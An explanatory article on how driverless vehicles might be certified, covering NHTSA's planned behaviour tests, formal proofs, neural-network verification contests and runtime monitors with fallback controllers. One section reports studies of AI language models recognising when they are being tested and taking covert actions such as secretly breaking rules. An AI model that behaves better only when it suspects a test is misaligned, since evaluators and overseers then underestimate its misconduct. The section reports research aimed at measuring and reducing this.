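The United States has no federal standard for how a driverless car should behave in traffic. Existing standards mostly cover equipment. For example, in June 2026 NHTSA proposed adapting its brake standard to cars without pedals. The test would measure stopping distance from the moment the driving system transmits an electronic braking command, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The test begins after the software has decided to brake, so a car could pass and still hit a child.

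NHTSA intends to fill this gap with tests of "behavioral competencies", the things a driving system must be able to do on the road, and announced the start of the process on 10 March 2026. According to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the resulting standard would have to be practicable and objective, with test procedures that let manufacturers make sure their vehicles comply. Manufacturers need such procedures because US carmakers certify their own vehicles. In Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, says a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements.

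Such tests could show, before a car reaches the public, that it lacks a basic ability. Stillman mentions Waymo cars that drove through construction zones at speed and others that failed to slow or stop for school buses. A crew could stage either situation on a track, and the company could not convincingly defend a car that kept failing. NHTSA now deals with such faults one at a time, through investigations and recalls after they appear on the road.

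According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), NHTSA's standardized tests showed that current automatic emergency braking systems struggle at high speeds and in low light. The agency cited these results in November 2026 when it proposed giving major manufacturers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its braking standard.

Passing a staged test establishes much less than failing one. If a car stops for a dummy in all five runs, the result rules out only failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 300 runs without a failure, and those runs have to cover varied conditions, since repeating one easy case shows only that the car can handle that case.

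Developers could also tune their software to a published test. NHTSA could make this harder by publishing a range for each parameter and drawing the values at random on the day of the test. But then a car might pass with one set of values and fail with another, so manufacturers would find it harder to be sure that the car complies.

The plan is at an early stage. The first formal step is an advance notice, in which NHTSA asks for comments before it drafts a rule. In early September, Fischer (2026) reported in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that NHTSA was still developing the notice and planned to publish it in October. Legal 500's 19 November round-up, *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), covers new proposals on tyres and vehicle lights but does not mention a notice on competencies.

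Morrison hopes to finish the standard before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million consortium, announced in July 2026, that will gather data for the standard. If the consortium takes the full three years, it will finish after that target, so the standard may have to rely on partial results. NHTSA has withdrawn AV STEP, its proposal for a voluntary federal programme to evaluate driverless vehicles.

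In June 2026 the United States joined China, Japan and European countries in voting for a United Nations regulation on driverless vehicles. NHTSA's summary of the draft lists requirements for a safety case and for the manufacturer's test environment. Assessors could therefore question whether the manufacturer's simulator can be trusted, which a track test of the finished car would not address.

### Systems that recognize a test

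A test is informative only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2015 US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with their own measuring equipment on board.

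Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but AI language models, which now run many software agents, can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. A staged task often contains clues that it is a test, such as an invented company with oddly tidy files, or a password left conveniently for a dishonest agent to find.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from both, and asked which were tests. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline.

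A model's recognition that it is being tested matters little unless it changes the model's behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

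But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. In one experimental training run, this recognition rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers found evidence that recognizing a test made covert actions less likely, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

If an agent behaves better when it recognizes a test, testers will underestimate how often it misbehaves. For example, if an agent misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and unrecognized tests, but never in tests it recognizes, then recognizing 20.6% of tests would lower the measured rate to 1.6%. Recognizing 95% would lower it to 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate. The distortion could be worse for the most serious misconduct, because the scenarios used to elicit it tend to be the most contrived, which may make them easier to recognize. The 20.6% figure may also be too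 low, since a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

By February 2026 the problem had disrupted at least one safety assessment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports on the model's testing, describes a preliminary examination by Apollo Research. Apollo found no egregious misconduct, but because the model frequently mentioned being tested, Apollo did not consider the results good evidence of how it would behave elsewhere and declined to give a formal assessment.

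Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognize a test by building the test from records of real tasks. This works best for ordinary work, because the records contain plenty of examples of it. A tester who wants to know whether an agent would steal from a bank account still has to give it a fake account, and the agent may notice that the account is fake.

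## What mathematical proof guarantees

Tests and simulations check only a sample of cases, but a mathematical proof can cover every case, even when there are infinitely many. In principle, a proof about all possible inputs also holds for a system that can recognize tests, because it covers both test inputs and real ones. A whole street is too complex to describe fully in equations, so engineers prove things about a *model*, a simplified mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The guarantee extends only to the cases in that model.

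This work is called formal verification. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveys its use on machines ranging from pilotless aircraft to surgical robots. The main techniques include model checking, theorem proving and reachability analysis.

### How a proof covers every case

*Model checking* suits systems with a finite number of states. Suppose the shuttle's control program is always in one of three modes: driving, braking or stopped. Its sensor either reports an obstacle or does not, and a message from the remote assistant is either waiting or not. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. A model checker begins at the starting state, follows every possible step to the next states, and continues until it finds no new ones. Because the shuttle can only move among those 12 states, this short search covers runs of any length,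 even years.

If the shuttle can reach a state that breaks the rule, the model checker prints the steps that lead there. For example, the sensor reports an obstacle, the shuttle brakes, a message arrives telling it to proceed, and it drives on with the obstacle still in front of it. A tester might never think to send the message at that moment.

The number of possible states doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so a program with 100 such variables has more than 10³⁰. Engineers therefore simplify, for instance by replacing a sensor's exact readings with "obstacle" or "no obstacle", but each simplification may drop something that matters.

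In *theorem proving*, an engineer writes the system's behaviour and the requirement as formulas, then derives the requirement step by step while software checks the logic. The formulas contain variables instead of particular numbers, so one derivation can cover every speed between 14 and 15 metres per second without listing states. Luckcuck and colleagues list examples that include the navigation of a robotic ground vehicle and the control algorithms of surgical robots. These proofs often take a lot of skilled work, because a person usually has to guide the software.

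*Reachability analysis* starts from a range of conditions and calculates everywhere the system could end up. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 14 to 15 metres per second, takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to react, and slows by 6 to 8 metres per second every second. It will stop 16.45 to 26.25 metres past the point where it detected the obstacle. If the obstacle is 40 metres away at that point, no combination of those values causes a collision.

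For more complicated motion, software often cannot calculate the exact range, so it calculates a larger one that is certain to contain it. If the larger range includes no collision, the exact range includes none either. If the larger range does include a collision, the result is inconclusive, because the collision may lie in the part the software added. One study in the survey used this technique for a wrong-way driver heading towards two driverless vehicles on a three-lane road.

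### A proof that the shuttle stops

The shuttle's braking is simple enough to prove by hand. Let v be its speed, t its reaction time and a its deceleration. It travels a distance vt before the brakes act. It then takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels a further v²/(2a). The total stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

For the shuttle's speed of 15 metres per second, reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², this gives a stopping distance of 26.25 metres. A lower speed, a quicker reaction or harder braking shortens the distance, so the shuttle stops within 26.25 metres whenever it travels at up to 15 metres per second, reacts within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² or more. If it also detects every obstacle at 40 metres, it will stop with at least 13.75 metres to spare.

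Suppose dirt on the sensor cuts the detection distance to 20 metres. The proof is still valid, but it shows only that the shuttle stops *if* it detects the obstacle at 40 metres, which it no longer does. The shuttle travels 7.5 metres before braking, which leaves 12.5 metres to stop. The square of its speed at impact is 15² − 2 × 6 × 12.5 = 75, so it hits the obstacle at about 8.7 metres per second, or 31 km/h.

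The premise can also fail when the sensor is clean, for example if a child steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead.

### Checking decisions apart from perception

Many systems have to make more complicated choices than whether to brake. The computer scientists Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues propose verifying these systems' decisions separately from their perception. They put the high-level decisions in a program called a *rational agent*, which has explicit goals, rules for reaching them, and stored statements about the world, called "beliefs". Other software interprets sensor data and handles continuous control, such as steering.

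The model checker can then give the agent every combination of reports that the sensors could send and check what the agent chooses each time, without needing a model of the street. For the shuttle, the property to prove would be "whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle ahead, it brakes". This is weaker than "the shuttle never hits an obstacle", but engineers can prove it without knowing anything about dirt, glare or parked vans.

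The separation also helps investigators. If a shuttle with a verified agent hits a child, they can rule out that its rules made it keep driving after its sensors reported her, and can concentrate on the sensors and brakes. The reason for an action can matter as much as the action itself. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds because its software has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident.

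Fisher, Dennis and colleagues tried the method on an agent for a pilotless aircraft, using rules written for human pilots. One rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. Another requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. Two aircraft that meet head-on near an aerodrome cannot obey both rules as written. The researchers' formal version removes the conflict by applying the left-turn rule only to turns made for navigation. A human pilot would probably resolve the conflict by common sense, but a model checker needs an exact rule, so someone has to notice the conflict and settle it.

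A failed proof can also reveal a bug. When the researchers tried to prove that a simulated satellite would always return to its path, they found that it could try to move to two places at once if it received a new instruction while it was returning.

The method needs a separate decision-making part with readable rules. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) recommends using explicit rules for high-level decisions and neural networks only for tasks that suit them better, such as recognizing images. If a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands, there are no such rules to check, so any proof has to be about the network.

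### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants come from training. Nobody can tell what it will do by reading those constants, but engineers can still prove things about it because it is a mathematical function. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied an early prototype of 45 networks. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, including their speeds and courses, and scores five possible advisories, which tell the aircraft either that it is clear of conflict or that it should turn.

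One property to prove was that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruding aircraft is far enough away. Another was that it never gives this advice when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Tests could cover millions of combinations of the network's five inputs, but there are infinitely many.

The networks consist of weighted sums and an operation called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLUs make proof difficult. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), standard methods could easily handle the rest of the network.

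A very small network shows how a proof can work. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1. One ReLU receives x, another receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. Each ReLU either passes its number through or returns zero, so we can prove that the network's output never exceeds 1 by checking four cases, which cover every possible input. If only the first ReLU passes its number through, the output is x, which is at most 1. If only the second does, the output is −x, which is also at most 1. If both do or neither does, x must be zero, and so is the output.

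Two ReLUs give four cases, but each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No computer could check them one by one. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of them. It searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the stated range that produces a forbidden output. As *DeepSafe* (2017) explains, Reluplex solves the weighted sums straight away but deals with the ReLUs only as needed. It starts with a trial solution that may break some of the ReLU rules, then repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the repairs are not enough. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

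Katz and colleagues proved both properties, along with several others, on networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

Researchers now use ACAS Xu as a routine test. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest that included 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. Some of the original calculations had taken days or never finished. Three programs answered all 186 questions. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, which gives engineers an exact input to investigate.

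These proofs cover one advisory at a time. They do not show that two aircraft will miss each other, which also depends on how both aircraft move and whether the five numbers are correct. Some programs can analyse a network together with the machine it controls. For example, CORA, a contest entry, can check whether a network that drives a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time.

### Which networks the latest programs can handle

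The 2026 competition had 13 participating programs and 3,618 questions about 553 networks, divided into 30 groups. For the previous year, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 25 groups and eight teams. The networks in 2026 ranged from about 100 parameters, the constants set in training, to 138 million. These networks included image classifiers, sentence classifiers, controllers, a simplified object detector and small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

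The table shows how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, did on some of these groups.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
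| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The program did better on the largest network than on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, so size alone does not determine what researchers can prove. Transformers use operations that are more complicated than ReLUs. The range of inputs matters too, and some questions about the largest network allowed only one pixel to change. The groups also differ in difficulty because their creators often removed questions that were too easy.

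All the image questions in the table concern whether a slight change to the image can change the network's answer. For the transformers, each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its full range. A proof that the answer stays the same is useful only if the original answer is right, and the two transformers misclassify about 40% of ordinary images.

The traffic-sign results matter most for driverless vehicles. No program proved any of the 45 properties, and for 36 of them α,β-CROWN found a small change to the input that altered the network's answer. These were unusual networks, simplified to run on cheap hardware, so other sign-recognition systems may be less fragile. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, since one of the networks classified more than 96% of German signs correctly in such tests.

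The verification programs also make mistakes. The organisers recorded at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 programs, including one for the winner. Most of these errors came from an unfinished program with a late bug, but errors can also go unnoticed. A program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than any rival. The organisers penalise a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample, and the creators of these questions had already removed most of the images with known counterexamples. The competition therefore provides little evidence on whether ACT's extra proofs are correct. The organisers eventually want to require programs to write out their proofs so that separate software can check them.

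### Where proofs fall short

The shuttle with the dirty sensor is an example of what Luckcuck calls the "reality gap", the difference between the model engineers use at design time and the real world. Even a very small gap can matter. According to Ladner and colleagues, many verification programs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results, so an answer very close to a limit may fall on one side of it in the proof and on the other in practice. A system may also keep its own model of its surroundings, and Leahy and colleagues write that it is unclear how to verify that such a model is accurate.

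Perception is especially hard to verify because it often has no formal specification. To prove that a camera system detects every pedestrian, someone would need a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. It would have to include a person in a wheelchair and a child half-hidden by a van, but exclude a life-size photo of a person in an advertisement. Nobody has such a formula, which is largely why these systems use neural networks.

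Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, such as the resistance to small image changes tested in the competition. Another group of properties required a network to still recognize an indoor object after the camera moved slightly. The winning program proved 93 of these 100 properties, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. A third approach uses a second neural network to generate images from a few numbers, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. Engineers can then prove that a property holds for every image the generator can produce, but they still have to show that those images resemble real camera images.

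Any claim that the shuttle detects obstacles at 40 metres therefore has to rest on tests, which have statistical limits. If it detects the obstacle in all 300 varied trials, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the miss rate under those conditions is below 1%. The proof about braking is certain, but the combined claim is only that the shuttle stops in time for more than 99% of such obstacles, with the same 95% confidence.

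The specification may also omit something that people wanted. A shuttle that never leaves the depot satisfies the requirement to stop for every obstacle. A shuttle that brakes at 6 m/s² for a plastic bag satisfies it too, even if the braking throws standing passengers to the floor. An engineer could add requirements to make progress and to brake gently when there is room, and prove that the shuttle meets them, but only after thinking of them.

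### Using a proof to find what needs checking

Defenders of formal verification accept that a proof depends on its assumptions, but argue that it isolates those assumptions, so engineers know what to check. Fisher, Dennis and colleagues separate two questions: whether the system makes correct choices given its beliefs, and whether those beliefs are accurate. Proof can address the first, so engineers can focus tests and measurements on the second. Luckcuck likewise recommends using formal methods alongside other engineering techniques, not as a replacement for them.

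The shuttle proof supports this reply because its formula identifies four quantities to check and shows how far each can change, with the others held fixed, before the shuttle fails to stop within the detection distance.

| Quantity | Value in the proof | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection distance | 40 m | at least 26.3 m |
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | at most 1.4 s |
| Braking | 6 m/s² | at least 3.5 m/s² |
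| Speed | 15 m/s | at most 19.1 m/s |

Test miles alone would not produce this list. It shows that the shuttle is safe on a wet road that reduces braking to 4 m/s², or with a reaction time of one second, but not with both, because together they raise the stopping distance to 43 metres. Engineers can measure braking and reaction time on a track, but detection distance can change from one hour to the next. It therefore needs continual checking while the shuttle runs, perhaps with a second sensor that would reveal that the first one is dirty.

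The table includes only the assumptions that appear in the formula, but the proof also assumes that the obstacle doesn't move. Suppose a cyclist rides towards the shuttle at 5 metres per second. The shuttle needs three seconds to stop, during which it travels 26.25 metres and the cyclist travels 15. Together they cover 41.25 metres, so if the shuttle detects the cyclist at 40 metres, they collide just before it stops. All four quantities are within their limits, so an engineer who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

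## Programs that check the system while it runs

Some assumptions behind the shuttle's braking proof, such as the detection distance, need checking throughout every trip. Engineers can check them with a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares a running system's behaviour with a stated rule and reports or reacts to violations. Computer scientists call this approach *runtime verification*. A monitor examines only what the system does, so it cannot show how the system would handle a situation that has not come up. But it doesn't need a model of the street or a search through billions of states.

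### From a rule to a verdict

Engineers first write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The usual version adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Suppose the shuttle's software produces an event every half second, which records whether the sensor reports an obstacle and whether the brakes are on. One rule could be

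always (obstacle → next (brakes on)).

This means that whenever an event includes an obstacle, the brakes must be on at the next event.

Software then compiles the rule into a monitor. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) describes the standard method. The software builds two automata, which are simple machines that move from state to state as they read events. One tracks whether future events could still satisfy the rule, and the other tracks whether they could still violate it. The verdict is "violated" if the rule can no longer be satisfied, "satisfied" if it can no longer be violated, and "undecided" otherwise.

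In the table, the monitor reads five events from the shuttle. Just before the fifth, the remote assistant sends the shuttle a message to proceed, and the shuttle releases its brakes with the obstacle still in front of it.

| Event | Obstacle reported | Brakes | State of the monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Off | Nothing due | Undecided |
| 2 | Yes | Off | Brakes due at next event | Undecided |
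| 3 | Yes | On | Brakes due at next event | Undecided |
| 4 | Yes | On | Brakes due at next event | Undecided |
| 5 | Yes | Off | Rule broken | Violated |

The last verdict is permanent. If the brakes had stayed on, the verdict would still have been "undecided", because the shuttle could have broken the rule at the sixth event or any later one. For the same reason, no amount of correct braking would have changed it to "satisfied".

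### Rules that no finite record can settle

*Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) explains that when a rule forbids something forever, a monitor can catch a violation but can never confirm that the system will always comply. If a rule instead requires something to happen eventually, the monitor can confirm compliance but never a violation. For example, if a shuttle must eventually reach the depot, its arrival satisfies the rule, but no delay violates it, because the shuttle might still arrive later.

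Some rules combine both problems. Ferrando and Cardoso give the example of a rover that patrols a nuclear facility and must keep returning to inspect tank 1, with no limit on the time between inspections. A monitor can never reach a verdict on this rule, because however long the record is, the rover might keep inspecting the tank forever or might never return to it.

They add a fourth verdict, "give up", for these cases. For each undecided state of the monitor, their software checks whether any sequence of events leads to "satisfied" or "violated". If none does, the monitor reports "give up" and frees its computing power for other work. Engineers can often avoid the problem by adding a deadline. If the rover must inspect tank 1 at least once an hour, a monitor can report a violation as soon as an hour passes without an inspection.

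### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Monitors can also check whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) used a model checker to prove that a delivery robot would always stop before hitting an obstacle, provided obstacles never moved faster than 0.2 metres per second. They then ran the robot in a simulation with a monitor that looked for faster obstacles within a set distance, the reaction radius. When the monitor found one, the robot braked so that it would at least be stationary if the obstacle reached it.

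The researchers varied the obstacle's top speed and the reaction radius, and counted collisions. With a suitable radius, the robot avoided collisions in some conditions that the proof did not cover. It still hit obstacles that moved too fast, and when the radius was too small, it also hit obstacles that stayed within the assumed speed limit. The simulation had only one lane and one moving obstacle, so it shows little about how well the method would work on a street.

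Detecting a false assumption helps only if there is still time to act. If a monitor first detects the oncoming cyclist from the earlier example at 40 metres, the shuttle cannot stop in time, so it would have to slow down in advance wherever cyclists might approach. At 14 metres per second, it would stop with about 2.5 metres to spare.

### A simple controller in reserve

A monitor can help prevent a crash only if something acts on its report. The *Simplex architecture*, also known as "doer and checker", therefore gives the system a second controller that can take over. Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, presents it as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

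A complex controller, which can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, normally drives the vehicle. A much simpler safety controller, which engineers have checked thoroughly, is on standby. A decision module monitors the vehicle and switches to the safety controller when the complex one is about to cause danger, then switches back once the vehicle has recovered.

The shuttle's safety controller could just apply the brakes, but the decision module has to switch to it while braking can still prevent a collision. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the safety controller can keep the system safe from there on. At full speed on a dry road, the shuttle is in a recoverable state if any obstacle is beyond its stopping distance of 26.25 metres. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the shuttle travels 1.5 metres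 between checks, so the module has to switch once an obstacle is within 27.75 metres. The general rule in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) is to switch if the system could leave its safe region before the next check.

The checker is easier to verify because it has less to do. The complex controller has to predict what people will do and choose a path through traffic. The decision module only compares a distance with a limit, and the safety controller only brakes, so a short proof can cover both. *Certified Control* (2021) calls such a checker a "small trusted base". Engineers can rely on it without trusting the rest of the software if they isolate it properly and its check is enough to ensure safety.

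Some versions do not require engineers to verify the safety controller in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that work with checks during operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a system using this approach can always return to the last trajectory it calculated to be safe. Mehmood and colleagues proved that their architecture is safe and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft, where it prevented collisions even though the neural networks controlling the aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands.

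All versions need a safe state to fall back to. For the shuttle, stopping is usually safe, though not on a level crossing. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, performs a preset roll and pull-up.

The decision module also needs an accurate estimate of which states are recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on safe switching. If a wet road lengthens the shuttle's stopping distance to about 36 metres, switching at 27.75 metres is too late. If engineers use the wet-road limit all year, the safety controller will take over on dry roads almost as soon as the sensor detects anything.

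Finally, the checker has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault can crash the safety controller or the decision module, which removes the guarantee and raises the question of how to monitor the checker.

### How often monitors raise the right alarm

A monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. False alarms are a serious problem when they trigger an action, because a car that brakes suddenly on a clear road may cause a crash. Two recent studies measured both kinds of error in a driving simulator.

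Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, monitored software that detects pedestrians in camera images. Their rule required that once the software had classified an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, it kept detecting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 simulated drives with heavy rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the software failed 31 times without an internal warning, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, which puts the false-alarm rate below 3.6% with 95% confidence.

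The test favoured the monitor in two ways. Yang and Wang say they measured the software's failures against the same rule the monitor checked, and they give no false-alarm rate for the 69 difficult drives in which the software worked. In both failures the monitor missed, the software had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule covered only objects already classified as pedestrians, so the monitor repeated the software's mistake.

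The second study had much higher false-alarm rates. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a neural network to monitor Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The monitor reads messages between Apollo's components 20 times a second and estimates whether a collision will happen within three seconds. They tested it on cars cutting in on a highway and on an intersection with conflicting turning and crossing traffic. They adjusted the monitor on separate runs to give false alarms in about 5% or 1% of safe frames. The last column below is calculated from their published precision figures.

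| Situation | Target false-alarm rate per frame | Collisions with a warning | Collision-free runs with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway | 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Intersection | 5% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Intersection | 1% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

At a rate of 1% per frame, an average highway run of about 430 frames would have about four false alarms. The perfect score on highway collisions overstates how well the monitor performed, because a collision counted as detected if the monitor gave a warning at any point in the run, and it gave one in most collision-free runs too. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the crash, so at least half came before the three-second period that the monitor was trained to recognize.

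The monitor's warnings are still informative. On the highway, at the 5% setting, it flagged 49% of frames in the last three seconds before a collision, compared with about 7% of other frames. A common alternative, which calculates how soon two vehicles will collide, did worse. At the same setting, the alternative missed all 25 highway collisions, and at the intersection it gave a warning in every run, whether or not a collision followed.

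Collisions were also far more common in these tests than on real roads. Suppose the shuttle is about to hit something on one trip in 10,000. If its monitor catches every such case but raises a false alarm on 1% of trips, about 100 of every 101 alarms will be false. The shuttle could respond to an alarm by slowing slightly, but an emergency stop on about one trip in 100 would probably be unacceptable.

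Even an accurate monitor detects only the faults its rule covers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors on faults that make a car fail its mission while still driving safely, for example by skipping a required checkpoint. A monitor that checked only for driving risks detected none of these faults, while one that checked the current state of the mission detected 41%.

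### When information is missing

Standard monitors treat anything missing from an event as false. If an event does not include an obstacle, the monitor treats the obstacle as absent. Ferrando and Malvone show how this can go wrong, using a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The rover finds a cut in the first barrel and detects gamma radiation, so it returns to base for decontamination. But the monitor cannot distinguish a cut from a rust stain or one kind of radiation from another, and its record of events includes neither the cut nor the gamma radiation.

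The standard monitor then makes two mistakes. It wrongly reports that the rover satisfied a rule about finding no cut in a barrel and moving on to the next. It also reports that the rover violated a rule against abandoning its mission unless there is gamma radiation, although the rover acted correctly.

Ferrando and Malvone's monitor replaces each statement with two, "known to be true" and "known to be false". If an event contains neither, the statement's truth is unknown. The monitor can then return an "unknown" verdict, and a rover could respond by taking another picture. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever the monitor returns "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with complete information would return the same verdict. But an engineer has to specify in advance which things the monitor may confuse. If a sensor wrongly reports an empty road and nobody has listed that possibility, the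 monitor will treat the report as fact.

### A system that checks its own approval

Regulators approve a system for certain conditions, but parts wear out and surroundings change. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose *self-certification*, in which the system itself checks whether it is still within the limits of its approval. Engineers turn the conditions in the safety case into monitors, and the system maintains a "self model" of its components and what they can do.

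For example, a drone may have to send its flight status to its operator at least once a second. If its diagnostics find that the antenna is damaged, the drone updates its self model, and a monitor detects that the drone can no longer meet the requirement. The drone then searches for a solution. If it finds that the antenna can still send messages but not receive them, it can continue. If nothing else works, it makes an emergency landing.

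The obvious objection is that the drone is assessing itself. Fisher and colleagues define certification as a decision by an independent body, and they acknowledge that a self-certifying system effectively acts on its manufacturer's behalf. However, the system they propose only checks whether it remains within limits that a regulator has already accepted, and does not approve itself again after a change.

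This makes self-certification more useful as a reason to stop than as a reason to continue. If the drone's self-check wrongly reports a failed antenna, the flight is usually interrupted. If it wrongly reports that everything is normal, the drone continues outside its approved limits, and the operator has only that report to rely on. Fisher and colleagues note that some faults are easy to spot, such as a sensor that sends 10 readings a second instead of 20. A sensor that sends incorrect readings at the right rate is harder to catch.

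### The same blinded sensor

Suppose dirt covers the shuttle's sensor before the five events in the earlier table. The obstacle is still in the road, but every event now records "no obstacle" and "brakes off". The monitor never reaches the state in which braking is due, so its verdict is still "undecided" when the shuttle hits the obstacle.

The Simplex architecture does not solve this problem if all its parts use the same data. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the standard design, in which both controllers receive the same sensor readings. If the decision module also relies on those readings, and they falsely show a clear road, it leaves the complex controller in charge. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail together. Proving the decision module correct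 would not help, because it is applying its rule correctly to false data.

Suppose the shuttle fails to stop for ten obstacles in every million, and in two of those cases the sensor does not detect the obstacle. A perfect monitor that uses the same sensor could prevent at most the other eight collisions.

Engineers can catch some sensor faults by adding rules about the data. In Yang and Wang's study, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because the software had suddenly lost someone it was tracking. If the glare had been there from the start, the monitor would have had no earlier detection to compare. The shuttle's monitor could also require the sensor to detect each lamp post on the route, which would expose a completely blocked sensor at the next post. But if a low sun hides a child between two lamp posts, the data look the same as for an empty road, and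 the monitor reports no violation.

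## What an independent sensor adds

The shuttle's monitor failed to detect the child because all its information came from a sensor that the low sun had blinded. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a similar problem on 28 March 1979. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as intended. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

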